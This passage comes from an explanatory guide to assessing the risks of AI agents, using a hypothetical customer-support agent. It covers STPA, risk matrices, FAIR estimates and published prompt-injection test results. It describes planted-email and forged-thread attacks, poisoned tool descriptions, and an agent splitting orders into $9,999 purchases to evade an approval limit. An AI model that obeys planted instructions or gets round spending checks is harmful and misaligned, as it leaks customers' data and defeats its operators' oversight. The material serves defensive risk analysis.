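- Confirmation makes the agent ask, for example before it includes private information in an email.

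The data-flow rule is difficult to apply because, as in taint tracing, anything the agent writes after listing the user's events may derive from any of them. A cautious developer could forbid all email after the agent lists events, but that would prevent much of its work. A more flexible option is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. In either case, software outside the agent has to check each tool call.

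That software also needs a way to identify private data. MCP has only optional hints for this, so Doshi and colleagues propose requiring servers to label what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. If a label marks a field as possibly containing personal data, the agent has to ask the user. A company can probably trust the labels on its own connectors, but it would need some way to vet labels from developers it doesn't know.

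The researchers tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length for one that breaks a rule. Without the policies, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. It found none once the policies were added, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and notify the attendees.

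This was a formal model, and the software to intercept real tool calls was still future work. The model shows that the rules block the leak if the labels are right, but it takes the labels as given. It does not test how often they would be right in a real calendar or how many confirmation requests users would tolerate.

### OWASP's list and STPA on the support agent

The support agent's stakeholders include the person who writes in, the other customers whose records it can open, and the company. Their possible losses are private data in the wrong hands, money paid out by mistake, money owed but not paid, and incorrect records. Standard STPA then considers four ways in which each action could be unsafe. For two of the agent's tools, the results might look like this:

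| How the action is unsafe | Issue refund | Edit record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not take it when needed | A customer who paid twice gets nothing back | The record does not show a refund, so a later email leads to another |
| The agent takes it when it causes harm | The wrong customer gets the money | A wrong value replaces a correct one |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | A second refund follows before the first is confirmed | The record shows a refund that billing later rejects |
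| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Does not apply to a single payment | A clean-up continues through thousands of records |

Scenarios B and D appear in the table, which adds another cause for B, the missing note. The table also shows a failure the company had not listed, in which a customer never receives a refund they are due. The same analysis of "send reply" identifies the J. Smith mix-up, a version of scenario A without an attacker.

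STPA is less helpful with C. The thief is not part of the system the analyst drew, so the analyst considers the agent's calls and may never ask who else could make them. STPA-Sec is meant to bring in such security questions, but the analyst still has to think of the thief. Similarly, in A, an analyst using STPA can readily identify a reply containing someone else's data as unsafe, but still has to think of the planted email that could cause it.

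| Scenario | OWASP's 17 threats | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| A: planted instructions leak records | Finds it easily | Finds the leak easily, but the analyst must think of the attack |
| B: wrong or duplicate refund | Misses it | Finds it easily |
| C: stolen token | Finds it easily | Misses it unless the analyst considers outside callers |
| D: mistaken clean-up | Finds it only with a generous reading | Finds it easily |

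A company with limited time could use the OWASP list for attacks and the four-way table for everything else. The support agent has four tools, so its full table has only 16 cells.

The analysis also yields draft rules in the style of Doshi and colleagues. A reply may contain data only from the recipient's own record, and a refund must follow a lookup of the same customer. The first rule depends on identifying the recipient correctly. An attacker could forge a customer's address and have the reply sent to a different one, so the company has to check the address that will receive the email.

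### Failures between agents

The company might later split the work among an agent that sorts email, one that decides refunds and one that writes replies. Reid and colleagues warn that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection. They describe six failure modes that can arise even when one organisation controls every agent, and illustrate them with invented cases:

- **Cascading reliability failures.** A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K. Other agents then order materials, reorganise the factory and book trucks for the larger figure.
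- **Communication failures.** An agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. A public relations agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes another blackout.
- **Monoculture collapse.** Five fraud-detection agents built on the same model all miss the same scheme, and their agreement looks like confirmation.
- **Conformity bias.** Agents planning a product launch fall in with an early suggestion and neglect better sales channels.
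- **Deficient theory of mind.** One agent orders stock for an expected surge in demand while another raises prices so far that the demand disappears. Neither takes account of what the other will do.
- **Mixed motives.** An inventory agent wants more stock and a cash-flow agent wants less. When the cash-flow agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the inventory agent splits them into purchases of $9,999.

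The last case applies to the support company even while it has only one agent. The $200 limit applies to each refund, so the agent could pay a $350 claim as two refunds of $175. Monoculture matters if the company adds an agent to check refunds. A checker built on the same model may misread an email in the same way as the first agent, which would leave the company with less protection than it expects.

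A list of scenarios for several agents therefore needs to cover the messages between them. For each message, the assessor can ask what happens if it is wrong, or if the receiving agent misunderstands it or accepts it without checking. Reid and colleagues favour simulations of the whole system over tests of single agents, because an agent may behave differently after several rounds of messages. Their report covers only part of an assessment, since it concentrates on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones and leaves the organisation to judge how severe each failure would be.

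The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a cascade that begins with a small flaw in coordination, which makes agents replan and hand tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some parts fail, agents invent results, and other agents accept those results. One agent then picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which compromises another agent and exposes sensitive data. This would be hard to foresee by examining any single agent.

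### Drafting the analysis with a language model

STPA is slow and tedious, so researchers have started to use language models to draft it. The model lists many possible failures, and an engineer judges them. Tetteh and colleagues point out that the drafting tool may cite a safety standard that does not exist, write a constraint too vague to test, or leave no record of which prompt and model produced the analysis.

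They built a tool with several checks:

1. The model drafts the losses, hazards and control structure freely. The program then creates a slot for each of the four ways in which every control action could be unsafe, and the model must fill the slot or explain why it does not apply.
2. Eight automatic validators look for problems such as vague wording, overconfidence, unverified standards and missing links.
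3. If the user runs several models, the program compares their analyses by meaning. An earlier version compared labels and reported total disagreement whenever two models gave the same item different names.
4. A log records every call to a model, and a separate file records the settings needed to repeat the run.
5. The program will not export a PDF or send the report by email while errors remain, unless an engineer gives a written reason. The engineer can always read the draft.

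The first check is the most valuable because it prevents the model from skipping an action, but it covers only actions the model has already put in the control structure. If the draft for the support agent left out "edit record", no empty slot would reveal the omission, and scenario D might never appear. A person should therefore compare the control structure with the company's map before the model continues.

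In an adversarial test (n = 20), adding the tool's 21 principles for good analysis to the prompt raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no such effect. This is encouraging, but the test measures how the tool behaves, not how many real hazards it finds. The tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system across models from five vendors, and a longer list is not necessarily better. When Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design, the stronger pair of models recovered all eight rules that govern its machinery, while the weaker pair recovered three.

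Language models have similar problems with FMEA. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) finds that they speed up drafting and suggest new failures, but that their estimates of severity, occurrence and detection are inconsistent. It concludes that people need to validate the results. A company can reasonably use a model to add scenarios to its list, but a person should decide when the list is complete.

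### Knowing whether the list is complete

No method can prove that a list of scenarios is complete. STPA can cover every action in a diagram, but the diagram may leave something out. Published lists lag behind new attacks, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that existing frameworks may miss some attacks unique to agents. The company can still look for signs that its list is incomplete.

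A check for missing scenarios can start with the map. Every change the agent can make and every route out of the company should appear in at least one scenario, or have a note explaining why it does not. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) criticises earlier classifications of agent failures for not linking them to parts of the system, and checking scenarios against the map makes that link. For the support agent, the check would show that the scenarios miss the refund note, which may print on a customer's receipt. Scenario A mentions only email, so it needs a variant for data that leaves through billing.

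Two assessors can also list failure scenarios separately, then compare their lists to estimate how many they both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population this way, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many are caught both times. Software engineers have borrowed the method to estimate undiscovered bugs. If one assessor finds *n*₁ scenarios, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. If the lists have 12 and 10 scenarios, with 8 in common, the estimate is 15. The assessors have found 14 between them, which suggests about one is missing.

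The estimate assumes that the assessors work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find, but neither is quite true. Two security engineers may both think of stolen tokens and both forget duplicate refunds, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low. Two language models with similar training could have the same problem. It is better to pair a security engineer with someone from the refunds team. If many scenarios appear on only one list, that is a good reason to keep looking.

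Testing can reveal further scenarios, but Reid and colleagues caution against treating an absence of observed failures as evidence of safety. They also ask whether an assessment covers all the relevant cases, a property they call content validity. To find rare failures, they prefer deliberate interference to repeating tests many times under normal conditions. For example, the support company could make the billing connector time out, or give two test customers the same name, and see what the agent does.

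Nobody will think of every possible failure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. For example, a daily cap on total refunds would limit the loss from any refund failure, including one that nobody anticipated.

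## Scoring likelihood and impact

The support company has limited time to deal with its four failure scenarios, so an assessor ranks them by scoring the impact and likelihood of each, usually on a scale from one to five. The first scores are for inherent risk, with only the $200 refund limit in place.

### What makes an agent riskier

IMDA lists five factors that affect impact and five that affect likelihood. For the support agent, they come out roughly like this:

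| Factor | Affects | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Impact | Low, since the agent handles payments and personal data |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | High, and the agent's notes stay on the records |
| Access to external systems | Impact | Moderate, since it can email anyone who writes in |
| Scope of actions | Impact | It can write as well as read, but has only four tools |
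| Reversibility | Impact | Poor for emails, partial for refunds |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Moderate, since it has instructions but picks each call itself |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Low for most emails, higher for disputed charges |
| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | High, since anyone can send it text |
| Outside suppliers | Likelihood | Depends on who runs the agent and how much the company can see |
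| System complexity | Likelihood | Low, with a single agent |

External systems appear twice because the connection works in both directions. An agent can leak data to an external system or overload it with requests, and text from an external system can carry planted instructions to the agent.

These factors describe the agent, so the answers are the same for all four scenarios, which is a problem for scoring. Autonomy makes mistakes such as B and D more likely, but it does not affect C. The likelihood of C depends on where the company keeps the token and how long it stays valid, and neither is on the list. IMDA calls the list non-exhaustive and recommends threat modelling to work out specific attacks. The factors are most useful as prompts while the assessor scores each scenario separately.

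### ARC's scales and thresholds

Khoo and colleagues recommend five-point scales for both impact and likelihood in the ARC framework. GovTech's *For Governance Teams*, a guide to adopting the framework, defines each point. In shortened form:

| Score | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loss above $1 million, major irreversible harm or criminal liability | Almost certain, and regular in similar systems |
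| 4 | Loss of $100,000 to $1 million, or major damage to reputation | Likely, with cases in comparable systems |
| 3 | Loss of $10,000 to $100,000, or minor reversible harm | Possible under specific but achievable conditions |
| 2 | Loss below $10,000 and no harm to people | Unlikely without inside knowledge or unusual skill |
| 1 | Little or no consequence | Rare, needing a very improbable combination |

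GovTech advises organisations to adjust these definitions. A loss of $200,000 scores 4 here, but it could close a small company.

The organisation then sets a relevance threshold, which consists of a minimum impact score and a minimum likelihood score. Only risks that reach both minimums need explicit controls. An organisation with a larger risk appetite can set the threshold higher so that fewer risks need them.

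Khoo and colleagues apply thresholds to the two invented agents in their worked examples. One, a research assistant called "Researcher", searches the web and writes reports. Its company sets the threshold at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 for impact because the damage could spread beyond the system, and 5 for likelihood because attackers have already done it without special access. Ten of Researcher's 38 risks pass the threshold, and the register links them to 17 controls.

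The coding agent, "Vibe Coder", builds web applications for people who cannot program. Its company is more cautious and sets the minimum scores for impact and likelihood at 3, which leaves 25 of the 48 risks. Deleting database tables or files scores a moderate 3 for impact because the applications go to a test environment, and a high 4 for likelihood because a coding tool from Replit has already failed this way.

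About a quarter of Researcher's risks pass the threshold, compared with about half of Vibe Coder's. Vibe Coder's company set a lower threshold, so the difference doesn't show how much more dangerous the coding agent is.

The published scores for Researcher contain some slips. The appendix marks nine risks as relevant, while the main text counts ten. Two of the ten are numbered above 50, but the register has only 46 entries. The appendix also scores the inability to audit failures twice, with an impact of 1 the first time and 2 the second. Neither score is near the threshold, so the discrepancy does not affect the result, but it shows how easily the same people can score the same risk differently.

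### Scoring the support agent

With GovTech's definitions, the four scenarios might score as follows:

| Scenario | Impact/likelihood | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A: planted instructions leak records | 5/4 | One email could expose much of the customer database, and anyone can send one |
| B: wrong or duplicate refund | 2/5 | Each loss is small, but the company expects about 24 a year |
| C: stolen token | 5/2 | The thief can use everything the credential allows, but must first get hold of it |
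| D: mistaken clean-up | 4/3 | Repairing thousands of records is expensive, but the agent has to misjudge a task badly and keep going |

A's likelihood score could move up or down once the company looks at measured attack success rates. B's impact scores 2 whether the assessor counts one refund or a year of them, because a year of refunds costs at most $4,800, which is below $10,000. With ten times as many emails, the year's total would reach $48,000 and score 3, although each refund would still score 2. The company should choose to score either single incidents or yearly totals, and do so throughout.

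Suppose the company uses Researcher's thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Only A meets both. B scores too low on impact, and C and D score too low on likelihood. The company would have to protect itself against planted emails but not against a stolen token, even though it gave both the highest possible impact score.

Leaving out B is defensible because it costs a few thousand dollars a year, but leaving out C is not. A thief with a token that covers all customers could copy the whole database, and the low likelihood of that theft is a weak reason to have no plan for it.

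### The rule or the threshold

The simplest explanation is that the company set the threshold too high. A minimum likelihood of 3 would bring back D, and a minimum of 2 would bring back C as well. A lower minimum need not make the list much longer. In Researcher's appendix, lowering it from 4 to 2 would add only two risks: plans that do not meet the user's needs and the reproduction of copyrighted text.

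But the lower threshold only postpones the problem, because the scenario would drop out again if the company stored its tokens more safely and rescored C at 5/1. The rule's main fault is that it sets two separate minimums, so no impact, however large, can make up for a low likelihood. This is easy to miss in Khoo and colleagues' worked example because it doesn't apply the rule to a severe but unlikely risk. None of the risks that Researcher's company drops has an impact above 3.

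GovTech offers a repair in its sample thresholds for organisations with different appetites for risk. Two of the three samples have an override that keeps severe risks regardless of likelihood. Applied to the support agent, the rules give quite different lists:

| Rule | Scenarios that pass |
|---|---|
| Researcher: impact 3 or more and likelihood 4 or more | A |
| Moderate: both 3 or more | A, D |
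| Conservative: both 3 or more, or impact 4 or more at any likelihood | A, C, D |
| Aggressive: impact 4 or more and likelihood 3 or more, or impact 5 at any likelihood | A, C, D |

The "aggressive" rule, meant for organisations that accept more risk, keeps C, but the "moderate" rule drops it. This is probably an oversight, and a company that prefers the moderate rule can add the override to it.

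An override also has a drawback, because it keeps every catastrophe that anyone can imagine. A company can let someone remove a far-fetched scenario if they give the reason in writing. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deciding how an organisation should deploy agents, recommends recording the assumptions behind each score, the person who owns the decision and any remaining uncertainty. If someone removes scenario C because "only two administrators can read the token", a later reader can check whether that is still true.

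Another possible fix is to multiply the two scores. GovTech's *For AI Developers* seems to assess a fact-checking agent this way. It writes each score as impact times likelihood, sets the threshold at "3*3" and keeps six of 35 risks. The same six would pass whether the team multiplied the scores or compared them separately, so the example doesn't show which method it intended. For the support agent, multiplying gives A 20, D 12, and B and C 10 each. All four exceed 9, so C returns to the list, but it now ranks equal with B, a mistaken refund.

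*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) avoids this kind of averaging out. The framework, which is separate from GovTech's framework with the same initials, scores the whole agent instead of its scenarios. The assessor rates twelve dimensions, such as reversibility and data sensitivity, as low, medium or high, and a single high rating puts the agent in the top tier. The framework also calculates an average, which is meant to separate low-risk agents from medium-risk ones. The average has no effect, because any medium rating already rules out the lowest tier, and if every rating is low the average is always 1.

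Dealing with the public is enough to put the support agent in the top tier under this rule. A harmless note-taking assistant would land there too, because long-term memory alone counts as high. The rule is useful for making sure that nobody overlooks a dangerous agent, but it cannot help the company decide whether to work on C before D.

### Scoring actions instead of scenarios

Dayos, the automation company, took a different approach when it replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent. According to the case study that IMDA published, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions before launch. How bad would a mistake be? Could the company undo it? Could a person realistically review each step? The answers sorted the tickets into three tiers:

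| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket with the user, subject to a sample audit every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

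None of the three questions is about likelihood, so Dayos did not have to guess how often an untested agent would go wrong and could turn the answers directly into limits on what the agent does. A severe action stays in tier 3 even if a mistake seems improbable, which avoids the fault in ARC's threshold.

The method has gaps. Access requests are in tier 1 and permission changes are in tier 3, yet granting someone access usually means changing a permission. The agent also judges each ticket's urgency and complexity. If that judgement decides the tier, a misleading ticket could get a risky request into the automatic tier. The 60% figure is a share of tickets and doesn't measure how much risk they carry. The case study reports that the change saved $121,000 a year in licence costs, but it gives no error rates.

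Dayos's questions would work well for separating the support company's small refunds from its bulk edits, but they would not cover C, because a stolen token is not a type of request.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations combine the two scores into one rating with a risk matrix, a table with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The Australian government has one for its own uses of AI, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*. There, a possible event with major consequences rates "high", and so does an almost certain event with severe ones, so A and D would get the same rating. The agency asks for ratings that already take controls into account, which means they aren't directly comparable with inherent scores.

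The best-known criticism of these tables is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008). Cox examined their mathematical properties and found four main problems:

- A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than 10%. Very different risks can get the same rating.
- It can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one.
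- Its categories are not enough to decide how to divide a budget between risks.
- The ratings depend on subjective judgement, so two people can rate the same risk in opposite ways.

The tie between B and C illustrates the first problem. B costs the company at most $4,800 a year in refunds. Suppose C would cost $1.5 million. If the chance of theft is 1 in 50 a year, the average annual loss is $30,000, over six times B's maximum. If the chance is 1 in 500, the average is $3,000, less than B's maximum. An assessor could reasonably call either chance "unlikely" and score it 2.

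Cox found that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, meaning that the more frequent risks tend to be milder. For example, a two-by-two matrix might split both scales at 0.5 and rate a risk low if both values are below 0.5, medium if one is above, and high if both are. Among risks whose likelihood and impact add up to 0.75, one with values of 0.4 and 0.35 rates low, and the product of its values is 0.14. Another with values of 0.7 and 0.05 rates medium, but its product is only 0.035. Every medium risk in this set has a smaller product than every low one, so the matrix gets all comparisons between the two groups wrong, while random guessing would get about half of them right.

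Real risks do not line up so neatly, but negative correlations between likelihood and impact are quite common, according to the blog Eight to Late (2009), because many situations mix frequent small losses with rare large ones. B and C fit this pattern, but A scores high on both likelihood and impact, so any sensible matrix would put it at the top.

Another problem is that the scales are ordinal, so their numbers show the order of the levels but not the distance between them. In GovTech's definitions, an impact of 5 means a loss over a hundred times as large as an impact of 2, though the number is only two and a half times as large. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) collects many such pitfalls and concludes that matrices still have them, more than a decade after Cox.

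Better labels make risk matrices somewhat easier to understand. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people, using invented flood risks. Matrices did not always work better than a short paragraph of text. When each step on a scale stood for a fivefold increase, people understood the matrix better if the steps were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 instead of 1 to 5. Professional assessors might do better than the members of the British public recruited for the first experiment, but the paper cites other studies in which scientists and engineering students also struggled with such scales.

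### Estimating scenario B in money

The main alternative is to estimate how often a loss will happen and how much it will cost. A widely known method for this is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss over a set period. The Open Group, a technology standards consortium, publishes it as Open FAIR.

Loss event frequency is threat event frequency multiplied by vulnerability. Threat event frequency is how often something happens that could cause the loss, and vulnerability is the probability that such an event does cause it. The Open Group counts errors and system failures as threat events, so an attacker need not be involved. Magnitude covers six forms of loss: lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damage to reputation.

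Analysts give each estimate as a most likely value and a range that they are 90% confident will contain the true figure. To test this confidence, an analyst can imagine choosing between winning $1,000 if the true figure falls inside the range and winning $1,000 on a wheel that pays out 90% of the time. If the wheel seems the better bet, the range is too narrow.

For scenario B, with invented figures, the analysis might go like this:

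1. **Define the loss.** The company loses the money it refunds by mistake.
2. **Estimate the frequency.** The agent makes between 6 and 60 wrong refund calls a year, most likely 24. Nothing stops a wrong call below $200, so vulnerability is about 100% and the loss event frequency is the same.
3. **Estimate the magnitude.** Each error costs the refund itself and some staff time to sort it out. Together these come to between $20 and $260, most likely $65. Fines and damage to reputation are small enough to ignore.
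4. **Combine them.** The most likely values give 24 × $65 = $1,560 a year.

That last figure is too low as an average, because both ranges extend much further above the most likely value than below it. If the analyst assumes that probability rises in a straight line from zero at the lowest value to a peak at the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to zero at the highest, the average is the sum of the three values divided by three. This gives 30 errors a year at $115 each, or $3,450. Multiplying the two lowest values gives $120 and multiplying the two highest gives $15,600, but a year at either extreme would be very unusual.

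Analysts normally use a Monte Carlo simulation for this step. A computer picks a value from each range, calculates the year's loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often the loss would exceed any given amount. This matters for a scenario like C, where an average of $30,000 a year could mean 49 years without a loss and one year with a loss that bankrupts the company.

The estimate for B is useful because the company can compare it with the cost of a control, which it can't do with a score of 2/5. Spending $500 a year to prevent wrong refunds would probably make sense, but spending $20,000 would not. The company can also improve the estimate with little effort by checking a few hundred past refunds and counting the mistakes.

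### When a number is worse than a coarse scale

B is an easy case because refunds are frequent and have a price. The company has no record of successful planted emails or stolen tokens. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers deal with the risks of their agents, found that this difficulty is common. The developers lacked reliable ground truth, meaning facts against which they could check their judgements of these risks.

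Without such facts, a dollar figure can do more harm than a coarse score. Readers know that "4 out of 5" is somebody's opinion, but they may take "$6 million a year" for a measurement. For example, the FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* describes an agent that checks 500 suppliers a day and sends them emails. The article assumes that 0.5% of checks produce a harmful email and puts this at 2.5 emails a week, but 0.5% of 500 is 2.5 a day.

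The error also affects the article's estimate of financial losses. The article puts the cost of each incident at $50,000 to $250,000 and the annual loss at $6 million to $12 million. At those costs, 2.5 incidents a day would come to about $46 million to $228 million a year, and even the mistaken weekly figure would give $6.5 million to $32.5 million. The article then tells a hypothetical board that $80,000 of controls would return nearly 150 times their cost. A board member might well question a score of 5, but would be less likely to check the arithmetic behind that return.

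Defenders of FAIR can fairly reply that this misuses the method. The Open Group itself warns that an estimate with too narrow a range can mislead decision-makers into thinking the analysis is more rigorous than it is, and it tells analysts to value accuracy over precision. FAIR's defenders can also point out that a coarse scale still involves guesswork. Whoever scores C's likelihood as 2 has some frequency in mind, and writing it down at least lets a colleague disagree with it.

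A range that reflects the real uncertainty may be too wide to guide spending. If the chance of a stolen token is between 1 in 500 and 1 in 20 a year, and the loss is between $200,000 and $5 million, the average annual loss could be from $400 to $250,000. The company would know that it needs better information about the risk of token theft, but not how much to spend on that risk.

The support company can combine methods. It can estimate B in money, because it has refunds to count, and keep five-point scores for A, C and D, with a written reason for each score and an override for severe impact. It can replace a score with an estimate when evidence becomes available. For A, the most useful evidence would be how often planted instructions succeed against agents like this one.

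## What tests and incidents say about likelihood

The likelihood of scenario A depends on how many planted emails reach the support agent in a year and how often one of them works. Researchers have measured success rates for such attacks from well under 1% to nearly 100%. The tests used different models, attacks and numbers of tries, so an assessor has to know how a test was run before using its result. A company can't learn from any published test how many planted emails it will receive.

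### Attacks on customer-relationship agents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, ran a test that comes close to the support agent's work. They built working copies of more than 50 systems, including Gmail, Salesforce and PayPal, with MCP tools that match the real ones. This let them attack agents without harming real customers. They prepared the attacks as follows:

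1. The researchers chose a harmful goal, such as leaking customer data, and wrote a program to check whether it had happened.
2. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to make an agent running GPT-5.1 carry out the goal.
3. The researchers selected good attacks from those that worked.
4. They replayed these attacks, unchanged, on eight other combinations of agent software and model.

An attack counted as a success only if the harm showed up in the system itself, for example as data in the attacker's account. This is a sound measure because agents built with two of the software kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused in their reply. Anyone judging by the replies would have marked those cases as safe.

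The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the user was honest and a third party had planted the instructions, as in scenario A.

| Agent software | Model | Customer-relationship tasks | All 14 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 69.9% | 55.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 66.4% | 46.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | 40.0% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 35.6% |
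| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.4% | 41.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.6% | 25.2% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 32.4% | 17.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 9.3% | 28.5% |

Seven of the eight agents did worse on customer-relationship tasks than overall. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, is probably less safe than its 9.3% rate suggests, since a model that struggles with ordinary work in a customer database will also struggle to carry out an attacker's tasks there. GPT-5.2 appears twice with quite different results, so the software around the model matters too. The paper's text calls Claude Code the most robust agent, but OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 has a lower overall rate in the paper's figures.

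When the researchers asked directly for the harmful goals, almost every agent refused. The successful attacks gave the agent a reason to comply. In one that used Salesforce and Gmail, the attacker forged an email thread in which the user appeared to have approved disclosing confidential data, and the agent sent the data out. This attack closely resembles scenario A.

Still, a company that runs Claude Code shouldn't read 40.6% as the chance that the next planted email will work. The figure may be too high because every attack had already beaten another agent. Some attacks also changed tool descriptions or the agent's stored instructions, which someone who can only send email cannot do, and those attacks worked more often than planted content. The figure may also be too low because nobody tuned the attacks to the agent under test, as a determined attacker would.

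### Poisoned tool descriptions

An attacker can also plant instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads to learn what the tool does. *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 poisoned MCP tools and eight models from 2024 and 2025, running each case five times. The user's request was always harmless, such as summarising a document. The researchers then searched the test machine for traces of the attack, such as a new file or an outgoing connection.

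The attacks' average success rates ranged from 72% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. The agents also completed the user's request in at least 91% of cases on average, so most users would have had no reason to suspect anything. Poisoning a familiar tool worked more often than offering a new one (95% compared with 83%). A filter for malicious text reduced GPT-4o's rate only to 84%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose slightly with the filter on.

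The exact percentages deserve little trust because they don't fit the size of the test. In five of the six risk categories, at least one model has a rate of 98%. With five runs per case, a category needs at least eight cases to produce that rate, so five categories would need at least 40, but the whole test had 32. The broad result, that these models usually obeyed a poisoned description, doesn't depend on the exact percentages, though newer models may resist better.

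If a poisoned description nearly always works, the likelihood of this failure is roughly the likelihood that such a description reaches the agent. A company that writes its own few connectors and controls who can edit them faces little risk of this failure. For a company that installs connectors from a public registry, the source of each connector matters more than the choice of model.

### Prompt injection in recent system cards

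Developers report their own test results in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes an internal test in which an automated attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23%, so the attacks succeeded 0.21% and 3.77% of the time, respectively.

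The second test came from Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. It used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap between these figures and the internal ones comes from the extra attempts. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, in both training and the internal test. This may also contribute to the gap, since a model may resist an attacker it has trained against better than an unfamiliar one.

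OpenAI built GPT-Red because older tests had become too easy (*GPT-Red*, 2026). It has since dropped one test, called "Connectors", for this reason. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on that test and 0.910 on a related test of function calling. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against the same model in about a quarter of scenarios, so an assessor who saw only the perfect score might have wrongly concluded that planted emails were no longer a problem.

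Failure rates also differ between models in the same family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a failure rate of 2.87% for Sol, which, like Astra, belongs to the GPT-6 family. If both models were given the same test, Sol's rate is about 14 times Astra's, so "GPT-6" is too vague an entry for a risk register. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the two cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, had slightly lower failure rates than the flagship, Sol.

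An attack's chance of success can depend more on the setting than on the model. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, now an old model. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without those safeguards and 57.1% with them.

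These figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared in November, less than three months after Astra's, so a company should look up the card for the model it runs each time it changes models.

### From a test rate to a yearly figure

Suppose the support company expects 12 planted emails a year and each succeeds with probability *p*. An email fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all 12 fail with probability (1 − *p*)¹². The chance that at least one succeeds during the year is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)¹².

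| Chance that one email works (*p*) | Where the rate comes from | Chance of at least one success a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | Astra, OpenAI's internal test | 2.5% |
| 1% | Example | 11% |
| 3.77% | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's internal test | 37% |
| 10% | Example | 72% |
| 40.6% | Claude Code, customer-relationship tasks | Over 99% |

A company that receives 12 planted emails a year should expect at least one leak in most years, even if its model stops 90% of them.

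In the formula, *p* is the success rate for a single attempt. Gray Swan's 8.5% for Astra covers 15 attempts, so using it as *p* would give a yearly chance of 66%. If the attempts are independent, 8.5% over 15 attempts is about 0.6% per attempt, and the yearly chance is about 7%.

The formula also rests on several assumptions:

- **The company has counted the emails correctly.** With 120 planted emails instead of 12, a *p* of 1% gives a yearly chance of 70%. The company can search its mailbox for past attempts, but it will miss the well-disguised ones.
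- **The test resembles the real agent.** The model, the software, the tools and the safeguards should all be similar.
- **Every success does the same harm.** An attacker who gets one customer's address has succeeded, but scenario A has an impact of 5 because the attacker might get thousands of records.
- **The emails succeed or fail independently.** Suppose one type of attack in ten always works and the rest never do. Twelve emails of randomly chosen types have a 72% chance of at least one success. If one attacker sends the same type 12 times, the chance is only 10%.
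- **Attackers do not adapt.** This is the least realistic assumption, and it can make the result far too low.

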